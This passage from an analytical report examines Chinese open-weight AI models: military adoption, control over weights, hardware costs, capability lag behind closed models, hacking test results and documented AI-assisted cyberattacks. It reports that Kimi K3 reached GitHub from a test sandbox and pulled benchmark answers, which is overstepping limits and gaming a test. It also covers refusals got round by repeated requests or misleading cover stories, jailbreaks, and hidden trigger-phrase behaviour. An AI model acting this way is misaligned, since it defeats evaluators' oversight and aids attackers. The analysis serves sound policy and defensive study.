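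Open weights also create a risk for the PLA. If a military system runs on public weights, American analysts can download the same file and search for inputs that cause errors, such as a phrase that makes the system misfile a report. A secret model would be harder to study. Fine-tuning would change the model but might not remove the weakness. Cheung and Lau report that some Chinese analysts worry about data leaks and manipulation by adversaries.

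### One request under three changes

The May 2026 request is a good test of what open weights distinctly add. The project required DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models to run entirely on an internal military network, without internet access, for developing software and AI agents.

If all four developers had kept their models closed, the unit would have needed four agreements, or orders from above. Some developers might have hesitated, since open dealings with the PLA could bring American sanctions and MiniMax has investors in Hong Kong to consider. The state would surely have prevailed for an important command system, but for a project still at the stage of asking for comments, the unit might have settled for one model, or waited. Open weights therefore add some risk, mostly by making the models faster and more convenient to adopt, and they add more for small experiments than for major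 programmes. Closed models would also have left records of who supplied the military, which Washington could have used when deciding whom to sanction.

If the best open-weight models came from the United States or France, the PLA could still run them just as well on an isolated network, and the Llama studies show that its researchers will use American models when those are the best available. But requirements to use domestic technology would rule out foreign models for some projects, officers would worry about hidden flaws, and there would be no friendly developer nearby. These drawbacks would probably slow the PLA's use of the models in command systems more than in research or office work.

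This comparison is awkward for the House committees, whose first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". If that alternative is an open-weight model, the PLA can download it too. American companies and allies may still be better off with it, but it would not keep capable models away from China's armed forces.

Restricted chips matter here only because developers might have needed longer without them. The unit might then have had weaker models to choose from, though the effect would have varied by model. In May, Kimi K3 was still two months away. The Qwen models and most of Kimi K2.7-Code match Nvidia's older Hopper chips, so losing access to Blackwell chips alone would have made little difference to the unit. If the developers had lost Hopper as well, the unit might have been left with something like Meituan's LongCat-2.0. A weaker model would probably be good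 enough for translating documents or drafting medical notes. The weakness would matter more for the agents this unit wanted, because an agent works through many steps in a row and one early mistake can spoil the rest.

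## How open weights spread capabilities compared with closed models

The PLA could probably get a capable Chinese model even if the developer did not publish the weights, because it has influence over developers that few others have. A rural clinic or a fraud gang may be unable to get the model unless the weights are published. But the largest models need hardware that few organisations own, and open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones by some months.

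### Who keeps control

People can use an open-weight model without owning the chips that run it. Hosting companies download the weights, run them on their own servers and sell access, much as the developer of a closed model does. Control therefore depends on who runs the model as well as on whether the weights are public.

| | Closed model | Open weights on a host's servers | Open weights on the user's own hardware |
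|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get the model | Customers the developer accepts | Customers the host accepts | Anyone who can download the file |
| Who can monitor or refuse a user | The developer | The host | Nobody |
| Who maintains the safeguards | The developer | The host, if it wants to | The user, if they want to |
| Who corrects a mistake | The developer, for everyone at once | The host, for its own customers | Each user, by installing a new version |
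| What the user must own | A computer with an internet connection | The same | Enough chips to hold the model |

A closed developer can choose who uses its model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only trusted security teams access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at exploiting software flaws (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). A developer that publishes weights can only attach a licence, and Özcan and colleagues point out that licences are hard to enforce. Meta's licence explicitly prohibited military use of its Llama models, but PLA researchers adapted them.

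Hosts of open-weight models can still watch for abuse, for example by screening requests with Shieldstral, a small Mistral model that checks text and images against written rules. But if one host turns a customer away, another may accept them and run the same weights, and the developer has no say in either decision.

People who run a model's weights themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust, as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) noted when it tested GLM-5.2. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) met little resistance even without altering the models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks, testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

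Users can also bypass the safeguards on closed models. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many subjects, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. xAI and Google can repair those models once they learn of a jailbreak, but the developer of an open-weight model can repair only the next version.

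Mistakes are harder to correct in open-weight models because the developer can't update copies that others have downloaded. Suppose a developer discovers that its model gives the wrong dose of paracetamol for small children. If the model is closed, the developer can correct it for every user within a week. If a pharmacy chain has built an app on downloaded weights, the app will keep giving the wrong dose until someone at the chain hears of the problem and replaces the file.

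The permanence of open weights also has advantages. For example, a laboratory that has spent a year checking how a model interprets blood tests can keep using that exact version.

### Free to download, expensive to run

For a model to answer at a useful speed, its weights have to sit in the fast memory attached to the chips. The amount of memory depends on how many weights there are and how precisely the operator stores each one. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion weights. Eight bits make one byte, so at 8 bits per weight the model takes up 671 gigabytes. Rounding each weight to 4 bits halves that to about 336 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality.

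The table adds Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and shows the minimum number of Nvidia chips needed to hold each model's weights in their combined memory.

| Model | Memory for the weights | H100 (80 GB each) | H200 (141 GB each) | B300 (288 GB each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 at 8 bits | 671 GB | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| R1 at 4 bits | 336 GB | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| K3 at 8 bits | 2,800 GB | 35 | 20 | 10 |
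| K3 at 4 bits | 1,400 GB | 18 | 10 | 5 |

Chips usually come in servers of eight. An H100 server has 640 gigabytes of memory, slightly too little to hold R1 at 8 bits, but an H200 server holds it easily. K3 at 4 bits needs two H200 servers or one B300 server.

In practice an operator needs more than this. 4-bit formats store scaling numbers alongside the weights and usually keep some weights at higher precision, so Moonshot's 4-bit K3 files come to about 1,560 gigabytes. The chips also need working memory for each conversation. The developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, call for at least eight GB300 chips, and a configuration for serving K3 to customers lists 64 or more accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. ByteDance's reported deal for Blackwell chips in Malaysia works out at roughly $70,000 per chip.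 At that price, eight chips would cost more than half a million dollars.

K3's design reduces the computing needed to run the model, but not the memory. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model*, K3 contains 896 specialised sub-networks, called experts, and activates only 16 at a time. R1 likewise uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each step. But the next word may need different experts, so the operator has to keep all of them in memory.

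Most users avoid the hardware problem by paying a host to run the model, which can cost very little. Based on the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that one long simulated cyberattack using 100 million tokens would cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone who wants privacy without buying chips can rent them by the hour and load the weights. The cloud company then knows who is paying but normally doesn't read the prompts.

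A developer may be unable to supply even its own model, as when Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions to Kimi. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), the Bank of Italy economist Marco Taboga uses this episode to argue that weights are only one part of a service. Customers also need software that lets the model use tools and recover from failures, search systems that supply current information, enough chips, and a company that takes responsibility for uptime and security.

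When Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, it also released some of the software it uses to run the model efficiently, including tools for running AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. That made it easier for others to start hosting K3. A fraudster still needed to use one of those hosts or spend a great deal of money to run the model.

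### Smaller models lower the bar

Developers often release a model in several sizes, and outsiders make additional smaller versions. One way to shrink a model is to round its weights to fewer bits. Another is distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. DeepSeek used it to make a 70-billion-parameter version of R1. At 4 bits per weight, that version needs about 35 gigabytes of memory, compared with 336 for the full R1. Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, with 35 billion parameters, needs about 18 gigabytes at the same precision, which fits on a high-end gaming card with 24.

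Small open-weight models are weaker than large ones, though by less than their size suggests. *The best Chinese open-weight models*, a December 2025 guide from Understanding AI, gives scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters scored 43, against 57 for one with 235 billion. The smaller model needs about 2 gigabytes of memory with its weights stored at 4 bits each, so it could run on a phone.

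In a September 2026 report, the nonprofit Mozilla found that the best open model that can run on one server scored 10 points below the leading one, and the best that can run on a single chip scored 23 points below, according to Tom's Hardware. Mozilla therefore described the largest models as open but not runnable by most people who have them.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards were a year or less behind the best AI. A dangerous ability could therefore spread through open weights first to people with a server or someone willing to host the model, and later, through a smaller model, to anyone with a good gaming computer. Models that run on gaming computers have long been able to write parcel scams. A long attack on a company's network takes many more correct steps in a row, and these models may not be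 able to carry one out for some time.

### How many months behind

Estimates of the capability lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one, range from about two to ten months. The table shows five of them. Mantell and Stewart, in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), explain Epoch AI's comparison of hacking ability, and Epoch AI published a general estimate in May. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* describes CAISI's tests. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka gives the most recent figure in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

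| Estimate | Open-weight model | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including mathematics, software and hacking | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best models since January | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
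| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 3 months |

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails American models vary with the evaluator and the test. DeepSeek described it as roughly level with the American models of the day. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a tracker by yaroslavvb, put it only 2.2 months behind on Artificial Analysis's general index. AISI found it about five months behind on short hacking tasks. On a longer simulated attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model released seven months earlier that had not been the best available. CAISI put it eight months behind, level with GPT-5.

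Part of the difference comes from the subject tested. CAISI found V4 Pro close to the best American models in mathematics but much weaker in abstract reasoning, software development and hacking. An average across subjects or a single number for "Chinese AI" hides this variation.

*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag closed ones by 8 to 10 months on private tests but only 4 to 6 months on public ones. Public tests are easier to prepare for because developers can train models on similar questions, and the test questions themselves can end up in the training data.

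The Decoder suspects that CAISI has a political agenda, and notes that CAISI sees a widening gap while Artificial Analysis's data show a steady one. The suspicion is reasonable, since CAISI is part of a government that is competing with China. But the British testers also found V4 Pro weaker than its public scores suggested, so political bias isn't necessary to explain most of CAISI's result.

The figures also depend on when the counting starts and stops. Raschka takes an open model's score and counts back to the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. Claude Fable 5.1 reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's level 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, only because 29 more days had passed without a better open model. If Raschka had counted back from 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro, the lag would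 have been 52 days.

For the same reason, Epoch AI's higher estimate of 6 to 7 months, compared with AISI's 4 to 7, doesn't show that open models fell further behind on hacking. AISI measured the time from one model's release to another's, while Epoch AI counted back from October, at least a month after GLM-5.3 came out. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some of the scores behind Epoch AI's figure come from only a few tests.

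AISI's series, which uses similar tests throughout, shows the gap narrowing. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind closed models. For hacking, and probably for other long, unscripted tasks, private tests are a better guide than public leaderboards, so a lag of 4 to 8 months is more believable than 2 or 3. Kimi K3's hacking results also fit AISI's range, according to The Decoder.

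Open models can be fewer months behind closed models than before and still be much less capable. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a closed model that is four to seven months ahead can handle tasks roughly two to three times as long. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then improved faster still, so each month of lag now means a larger difference in ability. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On Kimi K3* that "the months are denser now", though he judged K3 to be at least four months behind and probably six, a shorter lag than earlier Chinese models had.

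Raschka's method puts the best American open-weight model on 3 December, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind the closed leaders and about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. If every Chinese developer had kept its models closed, people who download weights would have had capabilities about three months older. That difference matters to someone attacking or defending a network this winter, though another strong American release could remove it.

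### What defenders can do with the time

AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time. Defenders who can use the best closed models have a few months to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can download a similar model without the developer's safeguards.

Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview to chosen security teams. According to Fasano and colleagues, who wrote for Anthropic, those teams used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after Anthropic announced the model, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks on its own. Mantell and Stewart report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's hacking index, close to Mythos Preview's 165, while the best closed models had reached 171. Anthropic benefits from the comparison, but Epoch AI's scores support its main point that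 the security teams' head start was short.

Finding a software flaw does not protect users until they install a fix. Suppose a security team discovers a flaw in hospital scheduling software in May. The software company releases a fix in July, and a hospital that installs updates every three months is safe by October. If open models trail closed ones by five months, attackers could have a capable open model from September. Even a longer lag would not help a clinic whose old scanner no longer receives updates.

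The lead also goes only to defenders the developer has chosen. A small software company outside Anthropic's programme could use GLM-5.3 to search its own code, but potential attackers got access to the model on the same day. Closed models can also be jailbroken, so some attackers may not need to wait for the open version.

Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached a given score earlier with private models. This is another reason why a closed model's release date is a poor starting point for planning. Defenders would gain time if developers told them about a new ability when they first saw it in testing, perhaps weeks or months before release.

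### How widely people use them

Downloads show how far Chinese models have spread since R1. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of all downloads on Hugging Face and American developers for 15.8%, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. In September 2025, Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models there. The software newsletter Technically reports that Qwen had passed a billion downloads by March 2026, with 153.6 million in February alone, more than its next eight competitors combined.

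*Technically* cites a finding by the ATOM Project, which tracks open models, that about 70% of fine-tuned and other derived models between late 2023 and March 2026 were based on Qwen. Llama's share fell from about 40% to around 10% over the same period.

OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. Taboga used its data to estimate how many tokens went each week to the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

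| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models of the four US laboratories (trillion tokens) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four laboratories' share fell by almost two-thirds even though use of their closed models grew nearly fortyfold, because use of all other models grew more than two-hundredfold. R1 evidently didn't cause a sudden switch, since the laboratories' share barely moved in the year after its release. Kimi K3's weights cannot explain the later fall either, because Moonshot had not yet published them.

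Some of the growth came from companies moving existing work to Chinese models. The start-up Lindy reportedly switched all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars, according to Taboga. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen, which he called fast and cheap. But Understanding AI's guide also cites conversations with people whose organisations couldn't use Chinese models because of their brand or compliance rules.

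The remaining 77% of OpenRouter's traffic in July includes traffic to Chinese models, closed models from smaller companies, and the four laboratories' own open models. In Mozilla's more direct count for August, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight, according to Tom's Hardware.

Token counts also exaggerate the popularity of wordy models. K3 produced about 130 million tokens on Artificial Analysis's tests, compared with about 63 million for the median model. A customer who moved the same work from a typical model to K3 could therefore double their token count. Between May and September 2025, closed models handled roughly 80% of OpenRouter's tokens but took 96% of the revenue from models, because each token cost far more. A comparable revenue figure for summer 2026 would be better evidence of whether Chinese models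 are hurting American companies than the fall to 23% is.

OpenRouter's customers are mostly programmers who can change models by editing a line of code, so they probably follow prices more closely than other buyers. Its data leaves out, for example, a bank with a direct OpenAI contract, someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe, and a hospital or software company that runs Qwen on its own machines. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that no central source has complete data.

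Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model. An automated system that fetches a fresh copy every night adds thirty downloads a month, while a company that downloads the model once for ten thousand employees adds one. Many derived models are experiments that nobody uses after the first week. The totals also combine models of very different sizes. Among the ten most downloaded text models in July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that some were about 400 times as large as others. A billion downloads of mostly small models would be little evidence of how many people can run one capable of a serious cyberattack.

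None of these measures distinguishes a student's use of a model from a criminal's. A military unit that carries the weights into an isolated network on a disk might add only one download to the count, and its later use of the model would not appear in any of them.

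## What tests and recorded attacks show about hacking

In a government test in July 2026, Kimi K3 took over a small simulated company network without human help in one of ten attempts. No open-weight model had done better at hacking. Investigators of real attacks have mostly found DeepSeek, which is weaker and much cheaper, often alongside closed American models. They have rarely established whether the attackers downloaded DeepSeek's weights or paid for a hosted service, so it is hard to say how much the open weights contributed.

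### The British and American test of Kimi K3

AISI and CAISI tested K3 together in the week after its launch, before Moonshot published the weights. On 23 July, CAISI (2026) released the preliminary results from two exercises.

ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether AI models can turn known flaws they are given into working attacks. The 41 flaws are in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Models earn partial credit for each stage they reach, and the last stage would let an attacker run any code on the target.

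The other exercise, called The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 started with a foothold inside the network and could use up to 100 million tokens in each of its ten attempts.

The table combines CAISI's results with the more precise ExploitBench scores in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

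| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws turned into a complete attack, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps completed on the network, out of 32 | 17 on average | 11 on average | 28.5 on average |

K3 completed the attack on the network once. Only four closed models had done so before, and the two most reliable succeeded in six and seven out of ten attempts.

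One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. An attacker who can easily try again doesn't need a reliable tool. If the true rate is 10%, seven independent attempts would succeed at least once slightly more than half the time. In a real company, though, the first failure might set off an alarm. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for triggering alerts, and its designers had deliberately built a route through it. The two institutes therefore concluded only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems when someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

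The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the most those models could do. Anyone using the public versions has to get past those safeguards first, but K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The scores therefore exaggerate how much more an ordinary criminal would get from an American model than from K3.

K3 did much better on general benchmarks than on these hacking tests, and The Decoder suggests that distillation may be the reason. If Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, as Kratsios alleges, few of those answers would have covered advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block such requests. But the scores would look the same if Moonshot had never used Claude's answers and had trained K3 less on hacking. If The Decoder is right, the safeguards on closed models also limit what imitators can learn from those models' answers.

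### Stronger models since July

The security company Irregular, which tests models for several American developers, has run its own simulated attacks, and GLM-5.2 solved none of them. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 could keep track of a long attack and recover from repeated setbacks, but had no verified successes on a harder set of problems. The Swedish business site Realtid reports in *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* that K3 was the first open-weight model to finish one of Irregular's scenarios.

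Two months later, GLM-5.3 finished three of 13 scenarios at least once and refused none of the offensive tasks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished nine of 10 scenarios in a similar but not identical assessment, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon finished all 12 of its scenarios.

In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 performed much closer to an older American model. It produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model from April. Realtid reports that GLM-5.3 refused openly malicious requests but complied 64% of the time when testers added a misleading cover story.

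Some of GLM-5.3's apparent hacking skill came from memorized code. In one of Irregular's tests, the model repeatedly used such code although the testers had told it not to. In another, it had to find flaws that the testers had planted in open-source software, and memorized code contributed to about 80% of its successful runs. A model that has memorized the original program can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions, but this presumably wouldn't help it find flaws that were already in the original.

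The main evidence on Kimi K3.1 Pro is still Moonshot's own test. The model outperformed its predecessor on it despite the filtered training data, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Its score of 81% can't be compared with K3's 32.2% on ExploitBench, because Moonshot designed the test itself.

### How Kimi K3 got out of a test environment

Frontier Security, an American start-up, tested K3's defensive cybersecurity skills with free software that AISI publishes. The network settings allowed some outside connections, including to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. K3 used this access to download the benchmark's official files and search them for the answers (Ticong, 2026, *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*). This was less dramatic than it sounded in August, when Insurance Journal (2026) reported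 that K3 had broken out of a cyber-testing environment from AISI.

AISI called Frontier's account "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said users are responsible for configuring the software. Frontier said it had never meant to allow internet access. Both statements can be true, because a tester can leave a connection open by mistake.

Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, argued that K3's behaviour suggests it lacks the internal guardrails of other models, but this inference is weak. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have also left their test environments because of configuration errors, according to Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment*, and unlike some of them, K3 did not attack any outside website. In Singer's favour, the models in the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents were unreleased or had deliberately weakened safeguards, whereas K3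 was the version anyone could download.

The episode is evidence that K3 will cheat on a test if it can. It doesn't show much about how useful K3 would be to someone trying to break into a company's network, because that depends on what the model can do when told to attack.

### DeepSeek in real attacks

In August 2026 the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 said that Chinese hacking groups it considers affiliated with the state had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work and to develop malicious software. The firm obtained scripts and logs showing that the groups used DeepSeek throughout their operations, according to The Straits Times' *China's hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*. One group used DeepSeek to write attack code. Another attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that was probably DeepSeek, though TeamT5 says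 it can't always identify the model.

The doubling may have other causes. The groups may have hired more people, or TeamT5 may have become better at spotting them.

TeamT5's researchers say hackers like DeepSeek because it is capable, adaptable and cheap, and has weak safeguards. They had recorded no attack with Kimi K3, which they believe costs too much for hackers to run. AISI paid an average of $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5 on tasks that both models solved every time.

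In June, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). CAISI had found that model potentially harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models. The forum posts show interest but do not confirm an attack.

The largest recorded campaign began on 17 October 2026. The American security company CrowdStrike says that Vapor Panda, its name for a China-linked espionage group, targeted more than 200 organisations in 11 days, including foreign ministries, telecom providers and American defence and semiconductor companies. The group used ARTEX, a program that lets AI models plan and carry out break-ins, and ran it mostly on DeepSeek, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale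 and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* reports that a person gave the agents instructions in Chinese at decision points.

Between late September and early October, an attacker using the same program had stolen data from South Korean financial firms. The attacker mainly used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, along with Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6. Shinhan Bank reported a breach affecting 25,000 people, and Yegaram Savings Bank reported one affecting 40,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). CrowdStrike believes with moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. It thinks the attacker was probably an individual in China and has not confirmed any link to the state, iTnews reports.

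Reports of such campaigns often lead with the number of targets, which is much larger than the number of known break-ins.

| Campaign | Targeted | Reportedly compromised | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vapor Panda | More than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries | Nine organisations | All nine, by CrowdStrike's investigators |
| South Korean finance | Number unknown | Several firms, total unconfirmed | Two banks, by their own reports |
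| Groups followed by TeamT5 | Foreign companies and institutions, number not given | At least one, a Taiwanese technology company | Only by TeamT5's own account |

CrowdStrike confirmed break-ins at nine of Vapor Panda's targets, fewer than one in twenty. The actual number could be higher, because investigators can see only the networks they have access to. Even nine is serious for an espionage group in under two weeks, and CrowdStrike notes that Vapor Panda's list of targets grew when it adopted AI.

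### The software around the model

A language model on its own only produces text. ARTEX gives the model tools, keeps a shared record of findings and divides an attack into tasks for several agents. Based on its documentation, it appears to work with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, or with any service that has the same programming interface as OpenAI. Vapor Panda could therefore have replaced DeepSeek by changing a setting, although another model might have refused more often or cost more.

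ARTEX was also released openly. Google's threat researchers saw several groups, including extortion gangs, using it from late August. iTnews reports that its developer withdrew the code in October because of the misuse, but that copies and a commercial edition still circulate.

Experiments also suggest that this kind of software can matter more than the choice of model. The security company Semgrep tested how well models find a common flaw that lets users open other people's records. With a plain prompt, GLM-5.2 scored 39% on a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's agent program Claude Code, scored 37%. Semgrep's co-founder Drew Dennison said in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* that the biggest differences in its tests came from adding good software around a model. He also said that no open-weight model was then close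 to Mythos at turning flaws into working attacks, but Anthropic's results for GLM-5.3 have since made that out of date.

The security company XBOW found that mid-range models, both open and closed, perform strongly at many hacking tasks. Its examples included GLM-5.2, Grok 4.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, according to CyberScoop. If such models are good enough for most break-ins, the gap in hacking ability between K3 and the best American model matters mainly for attacks on well-defended targets.

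The October attacks support this, because they mostly exploited old weaknesses. Vapor Panda got into a Greek government body using authentication keys from a 2022 file. The organisation had probably not changed the keys since. Researchers at Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, say attackers still rely on stolen credentials and unpatched systems. Rohit Nambiar, an author of Google's report, called the ARTEX activity "a warning shot" from unskilled attackers and said he had no evidence of fully autonomous hacking.

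AI did make attackers faster. With ARTEX, a third group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0940, sometimes gained privileged cloud access less than three hours after choosing a target. The Russian security company Kaspersky found a similar change in attacks on educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The attackers broke in by hand, then waited two weeks before installing an AI agent, which took three to four days to gain control of administrator accounts. Help Net Security names their program, CyberStrikeAI, but not the model behind it, so the case can't count as an attack with a Chinese model.

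The speed of an attack matters most to organisations that rely on people to notice intruders. If a hospital's only security specialist checks the alerts each morning, an attack that takes three hours can begin and end overnight.

### Downloaded weights or a hosted service

The published accounts of the October campaigns don't establish whether the attackers used DeepSeek's own service, another host or their own machines. ARTEX's records might not either, because a private server can offer the same interface as a commercial one.

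A hosted service seems more likely. The South Korean attacker moved between several companies' models, including Grok, which is closed. Someone who already buys access to one model has little reason to build a server to run another. CrowdStrike expects China-linked groups to keep pairing programs like ARTEX with "commercially available LLMs".

Hosted access would also have been cheap. In one intrusion, Vapor Panda's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. At the rates AISI estimated for its simulated attacks, that many tokens would cost about $17 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $1,200 with Claude Opus 4.5. These estimates are rough because CrowdStrike did not say which DeepSeek model the group used, and prices depend on how much text the service has to reprocess. An espionage agency could easily afford either sum, but the difference would matter to a lone criminal trying to break into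 dozens of banks.

If the attackers used DeepSeek's own service, its published weights played no direct part in the attacks, and the attacks would suggest that DeepSeek monitored its service poorly. The open weights mattered more if the attackers used another host, and most if they ran the model on their own hardware.

The South Korean security company Genians found multiple indications that Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, has used or experimented with language models on its own machines. A state group has good reason to run models locally, since a commercial host could give its records to investigators. But an experiment with a local model is not an attack, and the finding doesn't show that a Chinese model made Kimsuky more dangerous than an American or French one would have.

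Restricted chips have even less connection to the known attacks. DePue found no recognisable chip pattern in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the main model used in the South Korean case, so its weights provide no public evidence that Blackwell chips were used to create it.

### Attackers use closed models too

Closed American models have a longer record of misuse in serious attacks. Anthropic said Chinese state-backed hackers used Claude Code in September 2025 to attack 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, with little human involvement. It called this the first documented large-scale case of its kind. Earlier that year, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, one criminal used Claude Code to steal data and set ransom demands, and another with little technical skill built ransomware with Claude and sold it as a service.

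The same hackers often use both kinds of model. TeamT5 found that a group called Slime22 got Claude Code to help it move around inside a Taiwanese technology company's network by posing as an engineer doing a security test. The security firm CyCraft found that a Chinese company selling hacking tools had used ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank. The company had about ten employees and at least four hacking groups as customers.

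In South Korea, the attacker asked Claude to help find Telegram groups where the stolen data might sell. CrowdStrike also found that the attacker had run some Claude Code sessions with GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, so a log file with "Claude" in its name doesn't prove that Claude answered the questions.

Attackers can also use a closed model through somebody else's account. SiliconANGLE reports that in one campaign in May, an intruder took over an identity at a cloud provider, gave it administrator privileges and submitted the form needed to unlock the provider's AI models. The developer's checks on new customers do little to stop this if the account belongs to a legitimate company.

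These cases show that closed models can be dangerous, but they can't show whether hackers use closed or open-weight models more. OpenAI and Anthropic can search their own records for misuse and publish what they find. Nobody has such records for open-weight models running on private machines, so investigators depend on hackers' mistakes. CrowdStrike learned which models the South Korean attacker used because the attacker had left folders open on the internet, and CyCraft found thousands of screenshots on a public drive. More careful hackers with downloaded models may never appear in the recorded cases.

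TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, says that Western models are "highly sought-after" but take much more effort to misuse. This suggests that safeguards on closed models slow attackers down even when they don't stop them. The extra effort may deter a beginner, but a state group with patient staff can find a cover story that convinces the model.

### What the security companies sell

Most of this evidence comes from companies that profit from fear of hackers. CrowdStrike, for example, advises organisations to run intrusion-detection software on every machine, and sells such software. The press release for its annual report on hackers also promotes Falcon, its security platform (CrowdStrike, 2026). TeamT5, Kaspersky and Frontier Security have similar interests, and Anthropic competes with the developers of the Chinese models it tests.

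Their commercial interest is a stronger reason to doubt the large round numbers than to doubt the individual cases. A firm can easily choose a broad definition of "targeted", but it would risk its reputation by inventing nine break-ins. Some of the more cautious judgements also come from sellers, including Kaspersky's view that AI in these attacks "does not yet present fundamentally new challenges for detection".

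The South Korean case has the best outside support. The two banks announced that they had lost customers' data, which they had no commercial reason to do, and the country's financial regulator warned on 6 October about phishing and loan scams. These statements confirm the thefts, but the evidence that DeepSeek did most of the hacking work comes from CrowdStrike alone.

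## Whether the weights endanger those who adopt them

Most users of Chinese open-weight models are companies that want cheap help with software or governments that want a model in their own language, rather than hackers or soldiers. A bank that uses such a model to write code and answer customers takes on four risks, and running the model on its own servers removes only some of them.

| Risk | What could happen to the bank | Does running the weights on its own servers remove the risk? |
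|---|---|---|
| Data sent to China | Customers' details end up on a server in Hangzhou | Yes, unless the model has tools that can send data out |
| Hidden behaviour | The model writes safe code until a secret phrase appears | No |
| Slanted or insecure output | The model repeats propaganda or forgets a password check | No, but the bank can test and retrain the model |
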